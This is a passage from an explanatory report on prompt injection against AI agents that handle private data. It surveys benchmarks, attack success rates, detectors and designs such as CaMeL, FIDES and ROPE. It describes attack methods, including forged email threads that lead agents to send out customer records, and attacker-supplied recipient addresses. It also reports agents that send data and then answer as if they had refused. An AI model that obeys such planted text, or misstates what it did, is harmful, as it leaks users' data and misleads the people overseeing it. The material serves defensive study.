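An unnecessary disclosure between agents may break a company's privacy rules or data protection law, and it gives an attacker more to steal, but it isn't necessarily a breach, because an outsider still has to get the data out. At the wholesale firm, the database agent might return a customer's whole record when the orchestrator needs only a delivery date. The record is then already in the orchestrator's context, so an injection that later misleads the orchestrator doesn't have to trigger a database lookup.

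## How often does the attack succeed, and do training and filters stop it?

The success rate of injection attacks against the same model can vary widely with the test setting. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

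### What a success rate measures

Tests differ in how many attempts they allow at the same target, and this can change the attack success rate enormously. Suppose a test has m scenarios, and one attempt at scenario i succeeds with probability p_i. If the attempts are independent, the expected share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds is

R_k = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

With one attempt, this is the average of the p_i. If the attacker had the same 17.8% chance against Opus 4.6 in every scenario, 200 attempts would have broken practically all of them. The reported figure of 78.6% after 200 attempts suggests that the attack succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in about a fifth. The wholesale firm has only its own scenario, and it can't tell from an average which kind that is.

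Tests also differ in whether the attacker can revise the injection during the test. In a fixed test, researchers prepare the injections in advance and run them unchanged. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and changes the injection accordingly. Fixed tests are easy to run and let researchers compare many models on the same attacks. But developers can train their models against published injections, so a low success rate may mean only that a model recognises familiar wording. Anthropic warns of this "false sense of security" in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 document describing the model and its safety tests.

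Papers also define a leak differently. OMNI-LEAK counts data that reaches the attacker's own address, while AgentLeak counts data that merely passes between two agents. Their leak rates therefore can't be compared directly.

### AgentDojo and the banking agent

Much of the research on defences uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. As Alizadeh and colleagues describe it, each test pairs a user task, such as adding an event to a calendar, with an injection task, such as stealing credit card details. The test runs in a simulated environment, such as a mailbox or a bank, which holds the agent's tools and data, including places where the tester can insert the injection. The banking part pairs each of its 16 user tasks with each of its nine injection tasks, giving 144 cases.

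AgentDojo measures useful work as well as attack success, because an agent that refused every request would never leak anything. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

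AgentDojo is now mainly useful for comparing defences and testing new kinds of attack. Newer models resist most of its original injections, but when Choi and colleagues inserted forged-data attacks into the same environments, nearly half succeeded against GPT-5.2.

Alizadeh and colleagues used the banking part to study the theft of personal data. AgentDojo's own leak tasks covered only data held in a tool the attacker could influence, such as a security code in an email. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent would give away anything it had seen while doing the user's task. They gave six models the 16 banking tasks and planted a request to email personal details to an outside address. The request came in four versions:

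- two ordinary details, such as the account balance and the address
- the password and one other detail
- the password and two other details
- the password alone

The attack succeeded around 20% of the time on average against most of the models, and 40% against Llama 4. Success varied widely with the kind of data the attacker sought. When the attacker sought only ordinary details, the injection succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. When the attacker sought only the password, it failed every time against every model except Llama 4.

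More models disclosed the password when the attack asked for more items at once. Only two disclosed it along with one other detail, but when the request included two other details, every model except GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was vulnerable to some degree. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the models' caution about passwords. If so, that caution would do little to protect the wholesale firm, because a customer's name, order history and contract are much more like an account balance than a password.

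Knowing the names of the user and the model helped the attacker only a little. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 12.69% of cases when it named neither. Naming both correctly raised the rate to 16.79%, while getting either name wrong lowered it to 11.1%.

In a larger test, the researchers added 32 banking tasks generated with language models, covering more than 30 types of personal data. In most groups of tasks, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o about 15% of the time. It succeeded more often when the user asked about account information, login and profile settings, or security alerts, and less often for payments and transfers. According to the researchers, an attack works better when it resembles the user's task. An agent already looking up personal details needs only a small extra step to send them somewhere. By the same reasoning, a sales manager who asks an agent for a customer's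 contact details may expose the firm to more risk than one who asks it to pay an invoice.

All six models are old, so the percentages don't show how often the attack succeeds today. The difference between ordinary details and passwords will probably hold for longer, though nobody has repeated this comparison on models from late 2026.

### Attacks that a machine improves

The newer *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces AgentDojo's fixed tool results with working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and the customer database Salesforce. An automated attacker looks for weak points in these environments, choosing where to put an injection and how to word it. A program then checks the state of the environment, for example whether an unauthorised payment has gone through, and the attacker uses the result to revise its next attempt.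 People reviewed the attacks that worked, and the finished collection has 3,876 attack tasks.

One of their examples closely resembles the theft from the wholesale firm. An agent has access to Salesforce and Gmail, and the attacker plants a forged email thread implying that the user has approved a request for data. The agent reads the thread, retrieves the confidential records and sends them out. The attacker doesn't have to override the user's instructions, because the forged thread makes the request appear to be one of them.

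Attacks with a planted component succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built on Google's Agent Development Kit, the highest rate among the frameworks tested. They succeeded about a quarter of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant framework. The agents used models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These rates probably overstate how often an attack hidden in the supplier's price list would succeed. The attacks included malicious tools and malicious skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. Both worked more often than text planted in the environment, and an attacker who can only send email can use neither. The researchers had also developed the attacks against a stand-in agent until they worked, so the collection leaves out the many texts that would have failed. On the other hand, a determined outsider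 might adapt the attack to each agent, which the researchers did not do in the final test.

Agents were much more vulnerable when using Gmail, WhatsApp and the calendar, the kinds of tools an office assistant needs, than when using PayPal, online shopping and travel booking. In the latter group, they often ignored even obvious injections. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the sensitivity of financial services and the rich exchanges in communication tools. Agents also did worse on risks that required them to follow information through several steps, such as data theft, than on requests to write something offensive.

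Some agents carried out the harmful action and then refused it. Chen and colleagues often saw this with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's kit. They suspect it happens because the agents issue several tool calls in one batch, so the model doesn't consider the consequences of each call until all of them have run. A tester who read only the agent's final answer would record a refusal, and the sales manager would also think the agent had refused, even though the records had already been sent.

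### Rates for current models

Anthropic ran four groups of injection tests for the Opus 5 system card. One used 1,130 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, collected in a contest with 28 new scenarios. The UK and US government AI institutes helped design the contest, which built on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, including the theft of private data. The other three groups covered programming, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing.

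The table gives results for models that reason before they act, without the extra safeguards of the finished products. The Gray Swan column shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the other columns show the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Programming | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
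| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

No model is best in every column. Mythos 5 came second in the Gray Swan test, but almost 30% of attack attempts against it in a browser succeeded, about 30 times the rate for Sonnet 5. A model's Gray Swan result is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a browser.

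Average success rates also hide differences between scenarios. In the computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

Outside the Claude family, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan test was Muse Spark, against which attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The lower actual rate of 20.0% again suggests that the weak points are concentrated in some of the scenarios.

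Anthropic chose which results to publish, and its own models lead the comparison. The test conditions don't obviously favour them, since Anthropic ran its models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. But the test used a fixed set of attacks that no one revised against Opus 5. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had developed attacks against that model.

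The same three versions rank differently in OpenAI's own tests. In August, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna was the most resistant in these tests but by far the weakest in the Gray Swan test. One of the two tests may be closer to the conditions of an office assistant, but neither company's figures show which.

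In the same tests, planted text was much harder to resist than direct attacks by a hostile user, only about 0.05% of which succeeded against Sol. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against an opponent that also improves. TechRepublic cautions that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

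*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on October 7 for a later model, GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If OpenAI kept the test the same, indirect attacks succeeded about a quarter less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but also warns that in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. It refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injection and refusing harmful requests are separate skills, so a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

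Some of the evidence on Google's newest models comes from outside Google. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* described a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks that PromptArmor based on real incidents. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. If its account is right, Gemini 4 Carbon was vulnerable despite a perfect score on every other known test.

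### Training the model to refuse

Developers lower these rates mainly by adversarial training. They generate injections, place them in tool results, and train the model to carry on with the user's task. In the notation used earlier for the attack, where u is the user's request, d the private data and a the injection, the developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over a of L(M_θ(u, d, a), y*) ]

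Here y* is the right response to the user's request, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from y*. The inner part finds the most damaging injection for the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model to resist it.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. The developer instead trains the model on injections found by its own human or automated attackers. The model learns to resist those and similar injections, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will resist new kinds.

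In Google's report on defending Gemini, Shi and colleagues describe how the company used automated attacks to produce injections aimed at private data, then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. The model became harder to attack and kept most of its ordinary ability, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded some of the time. Shi and colleagues also found that simpler defences, such as marking outside text or asking the model to check its own plan, worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against adaptive ones.

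They concluded that a more capable model isn't automatically safer. Anthropic's browser results support this, since Mythos 5 failed far more often than the less capable Sonnet 5. A more capable model may be better at spotting a trick, but it is also better at completing the several steps a theft requires.

Training has nonetheless achieved a lot in a short time. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in programming and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. In the programming test, Anthropic's automated attacker had learned its methods on an earlier set of models and didn't adapt to Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often.

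### Detectors and warnings

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that inspects text before the agent acts on it. Alizadeh and colleagues tested one from the security company Protect AI, which looked for injections and stopped the agent when it found one. They also tested three other defences. One placed markers around tool results and told the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Another repeated the user's request after each tool call. The third limited the agent to the tools it needed for the task.

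On the original 16 banking tasks, the detector and the repeated request cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o to zero, and the tool limit cut it to 3.1%. On the 48 tasks, no defence reached zero. The detector and the tool limit came close, but the repeated request lost most of its effect. A defence that stops every attack on 16 tasks can therefore fail on a wider set, even when the attacker uses the same method.

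The detector that did so well also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks in the larger test. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because injections are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The share of its alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

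About 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. If each alarm stops the agent, the firm's employees will soon want the detector switched off. Making the detector less sensitive would let more injections through.

Anthropic's products use detectors called probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. Their effect varied widely. The probes cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in programming, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but by less than 30% in computer use, from 7.14% to 5.11%. Against Mythos 5 in programming, they made almost no difference, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on, compared with eight without them.

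The strongest protection was what Anthropic calls auto mode, which combines the probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier, a second model that blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder reported this result alongside OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

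Even if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,290 attempts, that limit is about 0.2%. But these were ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent. If each scenario counts as a single attempt, the limit rises to about 2.3%. Both limits assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones.

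Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If that were strictly true, the chance of success would be a product:

P(success) = P(model obeys) × P(probes miss it) × P(classifier allows the call)

The product of the three failure rates is small when each rate is small, but the defences may fail together. A false address for the accountant could get past all three because it contains no command for the probes to detect, the model treats it as part of its task, and the outgoing message looks like the one the manager asked for. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, a defence that checked whether actions matched the user's request let through most of the forged data because the resulting actions appeared to match.

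Developers can also warn the model in its standing instructions that outside text may be hostile. This is easy and sometimes works well, but a warning, like a role tag, is only more text in the model's input, so the model can still follow the hostile text. In Malla and Siby's shopping test, a warning stopped the thefts for some agents but not others. Chen and colleagues found that warnings made Claude Code and OpenClaw safer but didn't stop the more sophisticated attacks.

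### Comparing tool calls with and without the content

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, tries to determine whether the user's request or outside content is responsible for an agent's tool call. It compares the calls the agent makes with and without the outside content in its context, rather than looking for suspicious wording.

At the wholesale firm, the manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. After reading the price list, the agent prepares two tool calls, one to look up customer records and one to email them. The defence removes the price list, which contains the planted text, and has the model choose its next step again. This time the model only writes the summary. The price list must therefore have caused the two calls, so the software can block them. The calls depend on the injected text however the attacker words it, whether as a blunt command, a forged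 message from the manager or a fake error.

Legitimate tool calls can also depend on outside content, as when the agent has to find the accountant's address in that morning's email. He et al. allow for requests that leave part of the decision to the content, but an attacker can supply a false address for that part.

The comparison also requires at least one more run of the model to check a call, which adds time and expense to long tasks. The model's choices vary from run to run, so a call may disappear by chance even if the content didn't cause it.

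### When the attacker knows the defence

Most defences first appear with an impressive test result. The developers choose a set of attacks, add the defence and report how far the rate has fallen. If ASR(D, a) is the success rate of injection a against defence D, a test on a fixed list A gives at best

max over a in A of ASR(D, a) ≤ max over all a of ASR(D, a)

The attack success rate measured in a test is only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve with unlimited effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) set out to measure the difference, and Anthropic cites it as a reason not to rely on fixed tests.

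Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used general search methods and tuned them to each defence. Some methods used the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. Others used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes, or tried many variations and kept the best. People also attacked the defences in an online contest with more than 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund.

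The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero. The human contestants beat every defence, including a Protect AI detector and the method of repeating the user's request, the two kinds of defence that had scored 0% in the first banking test. They also beat MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and compares the tool calls. AttriGuard compares different things, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason to test any defence that relies on this kind of comparison against people who know how it works.

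The attackers in this study knew which defence they faced, could query it as often as they liked and had plenty of computing power. The stranger who emails a price list starts with none of these advantages, so the results don't show how often the listed defences would fail in an office. They still undermine the claim that any of these defences makes theft impossible, and they cast doubt on rates that developers measured only with fixed attacks.

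### What a falling rate is worth

Defenders reply that a safeguard is worth using if it stops most of the attacks that occur, even if a skilled attacker can get past it, as with spam filters and door locks. Anthropic makes a similar case for its browser extension. It tested successive versions against an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, and reported significant progress as it improved both the model and the safeguards.

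Anthropic also says that its adaptive tests are harder on the agent than real attacks are. The test attacker can optimise against the exact scenario and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with each attempt. If Anthropic is right, a success rate of 0.5% in testing would be lower in practice.

The reply is sound as far as a single firm and a single attacker are concerned. If an attacker plants N injections, a share r of them reaches an agent's context, and each of those succeeds with probability p, the expected number of leaks is

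N × r × p

If N and r stay the same, cutting p tenfold cuts leaks tenfold. The wholesale firm would gain a lot, at little cost, by replacing a model that fails 5% of the time with one that fails 0.5% of the time.

But the number of attempts, N, may not stay the same. Sending another email costs the attacker almost nothing, and Anthropic points out that one planted text can compromise any agent that processes it. An attacker who emails the same price list to 10,000 firms would have 20 victims at a success rate of 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. That assumes that all 10,000 firms use such an agent, that it reads the message and that nothing else stops the theft, so the real number would be much smaller. Still, a criminal can profit from a success rate low enough to reassure a single firm. An injection stored in a database also has another chance to work each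 time the database is queried.

Real attackers may also know more than is claimed, because anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on it without a victim's security team noticing. The Cato researchers used AI agents to automate this kind of search against Copilot. An attacker can't easily reproduce a firm's own data, its standing instructions or any protection it has added. But a firm that uses a standard product with standard settings gets little benefit from the attacker's ignorance.

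Low success rates reduce risk most when someone reviews failed attempts. If the provider notices one, it can block that text for every customer and train the next model to resist it. The attacker then has to keep finding new injections, so each theft takes more work. If nobody examines the failed attempts, the attacker can keep trying at leisure.

The firm can cancel this gain by relaxing its other safeguards. Suppose the sales manager used to approve every outgoing message, and the firm drops this rule because the new model almost never fails in tests. The model is now less likely to obey an injection, but a person is also less likely to stop the message if it does. Giving the agent access to more mail, records or tools can cancel the gain too.

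A lower success rate also doesn't limit how much data leaks when an injection succeeds. An agent that can read the whole customer database and email any address can send all of the data in one message.

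## Can the system be built so that a misled agent cannot send the data?

Some designers assume that an attacker will eventually mislead the model, so they put the protection in ordinary software around it. This software checks each tool call against a rule before running it. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so more persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker get past it. The attacker has to find a call that the rule allows and that still gets the data out.

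### Rules about recipients

The simplest such rule is a list of approved recipients. In *The Framing Gap*'s tests, a list of approved destinations stopped every attack, even when the model had encoded the stolen secret, because the software didn't need to recognize the data. That result follows directly from the rule, but the list also blocks legitimate messages to anyone who isn't on it.

A looser rule allows or blocks an address depending on where the agent found it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes such a rule in the company's mail server for AI assistants. The server records where each address appeared. The assistant can write to an address from the "From", "To", "Cc" or "Reply-To" field of a message, but not to one that appeared only in the body or an attachment. The owner can make exceptions in a configuration file that the assistant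 can't reach.

If the supplier's price list misled the wholesale firm's agent into trying to send customer records to a mailbox named only in the attachment, the server would refuse to send the email. But the attacker could instead name the address that the price list came from, which counts as a correspondent because it was in the "From" field. The attacker could also put a second address in the "Reply-To" field. The rule helps most when the attacker can't read mail sent to the addresses in the email's header, for example when an innocent customer forwards a brochure containing the injection.

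Recipient rules do even less against someone who has taken over a trusted mailbox. *ClawSafety* (2026) placed malicious emails from trusted senders among 14 to 20 legitimate ones. The agent immediately flagged explicit requests for passwords and access keys, whoever sent them. Requests for data worked best when they came from the team lead or direct manager. The agent examined the same request more closely when it came from the chief financial officer, and it treated automated messages with suspicion. An attacker who controlled the mailbox of the sales manager's boss would therefore satisfy the recipient rule and meet the least resistance from the model.

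### Drafts and human approval

Considus' server also has a setting that lets the assistant file mail and write drafts but gives it none of the five tools for sending mail. The company prefers this to relying on the model to refuse send requests, because a model can be talked out of a refusal but can't use a tool it doesn't have. The user then has to send each draft.

In the setting that allows sending, the assistant must show the user the recipient, subject and body, and then mark the message as confirmed. The assistant sets this mark itself, so a misled assistant could set it without asking anyone. Considus calls the step "a speed bump and not a wall". A firm can strengthen this step by having the mail software display the message and wait for a click that the model can't produce.

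Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the user notices what is wrong. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines an email and calendar assistant whose user confirms every consequential action. A vigilant user would catch a wrong recipient or altered text, but could miss data hidden in non-printing characters. Checking is also much harder on a voice device than on a computer screen. If mail within the company were exempt from confirmation, the remaining checks would still prevent a direct leak to an outsider, but an attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

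People also tire of confirming actions, and attackers can manipulate them into doing so, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns. Approval is therefore probably most useful when the software requests it rarely and shows exactly what is unusual, such as an address that came from a stranger's email. To show this, the software needs a record of where the address came from.

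### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the mail

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so they describe six design patterns for more limited agents.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
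|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't summarize mail either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change what the agent puts into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
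| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside content and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the outside content | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through outside content, since the pattern mainly guards against hostile prompts |

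A fixed plan stops the theft during the morning's mail summary. The sales manager asked only for a summary, so the plan contains one call to read mail and none to the database or the mail-sending tool. The injection can still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan.

If the request does involve sending something, a fixed plan protects less. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send today's schedule to a colleague. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, whom the manager named, but it can rewrite the message. If the agent is replying to the attacker, an injection in the attacker's email could make the agent search for extra information and hide it in the reply. The dual LLM pattern has the same weakness, because the model that drafts the reply may have private data in its context even though it has no tools.

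### Labels on every value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, closes this gap by recording where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an email, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it, and the interpreter tags the result with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call and its tags to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

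Costa and colleagues built a similar system at Microsoft called FIDES. Its labels are easy to write down. Let I(x) be T if a value x is trusted and U if it is untrusted, and let R(x) be the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its readers are

R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If the sales staff and customer A may read one record, and the sales staff and customer B may read another, only the sales staff may read a summary of both. The software can then allow the agent to send content c to recipient r only if

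I(call) = T, I(r) = T and r ∈ R(c)

The decision to send and the choice of recipient must both come from trusted sources, and the recipient must be allowed to read the content. The content can be untrusted, because otherwise the agent could never send anyone a summary of their mail.

The planner in FIDES works step by step, unlike CaMeL's. When a tool returns something less trusted than the planner's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. If it does read them, its context becomes untrusted too, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

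Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. To "create a calendar event if anyone has asked for a meeting", for example, it has to know whether anyone has. FIDES can have an isolated model answer yes or no and show the planner only that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry injected instructions. The firm can choose to let such a small answer influence the plan.

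### The contract that goes to the wrong address

Such a system refuses in the contract example. The manager has told the agent to take the accountant's new address from the morning's mail, but the supplier's message there gives the attacker's address instead.

1. The planner sees only the manager's request. It decides to read the mail, extract the address, fetch the contract and send it.
2. The isolated model reads the mail and returns the attacker's address. The software labels the address as untrusted because it came from the body of an outsider's message.
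3. The database returns the contract, which the firm has labelled as readable by its staff and by the accountant at the old address.
4. The agent calls the mail tool, and the software checks the labels before anything leaves.

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Trusted? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Manager's request | Yes | Allowed |
| Recipient | Body of the supplier's email | No | Refused |
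| Contract | Customer database | Yes | Refused, because the recipient isn't an approved reader |

Either refusal would be enough, and neither requires the software to recognize an attack. But the software would also have refused if the accountant really had sent a new address. The firm could solve this by keeping the accountant's address in a contact list that only employees can change. The software could also ask the manager about this one address, with a note that it came from the supplier's email. The manager could then phone the accountant to check it. This is a much better use of human approval than requiring a click for every outgoing message.

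The labels control what data goes into a call, but not everything an outsider could learn from the agent's behaviour. If the agent opens one public page when a customer is in debt and another when the customer isn't, the choice of page reveals whether the customer is in debt. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect leaks. Preventing them would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read something private. Paul's attack on Claude used this kind of channel to spell out a name through a series of links.

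### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables, without checking the labels, reduced the number to 21, and turning on the checks reduced it to zero.

The agent also became less useful. The ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four simulated environments when nobody attacked it, while FIDES with its checks completed 50%. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no hidden variables completed 42%, because it could do little else once it had read an untrusted email. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better and lost fewer tasks.

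The losses depended on the kind of work. The agent had to see a tool's result before choosing its next action in 5% of the office tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected fixed plans to suit most uses of an email assistant, and the figure for office work supports this. With a fixed plan, an assistant that also pays bills would fail at many more tasks.

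Tests of CaMeL on newer models show the same trade-off. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a multi-agent benchmark of industrial maintenance and monitoring. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the planner chose its steps before seeing the data. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the program used the wrong data.

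Two systems from autumn 2026 also have good security results on AgentDojo. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against its design, CoDA, even when the attacker adapted to it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that its runtime rules cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% while wrongly stopping only 0.8% of ordinary tasks. The second test replayed recorded runs, so the agent could not try something else after a block.

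All these results depend on someone knowing the right rule. The CoDA test used ideal policies for each task, and the runtime rules used the benchmark's information about legitimate targets. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any injection in AgentDojo used it. The experiments show that software can enforce a good rule. The wholesale firm has no benchmark to supply this information, so it would have to decide for itself which fields an outsider can write to and who may read each record.

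### Rules that change with the request

A system called ROPE tries to save some of the lost tasks by setting the rules anew for each request. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, accept three origins for a sensitive value such as a recipient's address:

- the user's request or verified identity
- a source that the user named and whose identity the platform has checked
- the user's own records, such as past orders

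Before the agent starts, a separate model that never sees the mail reads the request and chooses which origins are acceptable for each value. When the agent tries to send something, ordinary software looks for the address in text from an acceptable origin. It must find the complete address, so trusted text containing "notevil.com" doesn't permit mail to "evil.com".

If the manager says that the accountant's address is in Anna's email, ROPE accepts an address from a message that the mail service has verified as Anna's. It rejects the same address from the supplier's price list, even if it appears there as a quote from Anna. This would let the contract task succeed without letting a stranger choose the recipient. But it requires Anna's mailbox to be secure and the manager to know whose email contains the address.

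Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to change their plans as they learn more. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 49.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks. With ROPE, 0.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 36.7% of tasks. The agent completed 18.3% of tasks with DRIFT, which predicts a plan and has a model judge departures from it. It completed 15.0% with PFI, which hides untrusted content from the planner, and none with CaMeL.

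Hiding content sometimes caused a leak by itself. In one task, the user asked the agent to send access keys to Alice Miller at the address in the inbox. PFI hid the address from the planner, which then made one up and sent the keys there.

Rewording the attack made almost no difference to its success rate against ROPE, as expected from ROPE's design, but raised the rate against DRIFT on one model from 7.1% to 28.5%. For ROPE, it mattered more which model set the rules. Using Gemini 3 Flash instead of Claude Opus 4.8 raised the attack's success rate to 5.8%, because Gemini often relaxed the default rules. Forbidding any relaxation reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper models.

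The researchers who developed ROPE also ran the comparison, and their agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might do better with CaMeL, as they did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Across all of ROPE's standard tests, 51 attacks still succeeded against it. In 23 of them, the agent only repeated a hotel advertisement in its reply to the user. In 21, it sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a legitimate recipient. In the other seven, the user had let content that the attacker could write determine a sensitive value.

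### "Answer the requests in my inbox"

The hardest case for every design is when the user tells the agent to act on other people's requests. Suppose the sales manager tells the agent to answer the requests in the inbox. The senders now legitimately decide whom the agent writes to and what it looks up. The manager's instruction does not distinguish a customer who asks for an invoice from a thief who asks for the customer list.

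Attacks succeed more often when users delegate more to the agent. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything, 23.2% when the agent had to find a value in outside content, and 66.7% when that content also determined the action.

The strict designs avoid the attack by refusing to do the task. In one of the ROPE tests, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill by following the instructions in it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so the software refused to pay. If it had accepted that number, it would also have accepted one that an attacker had put there. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE had blocked a call, 83 failed because of the same problem.

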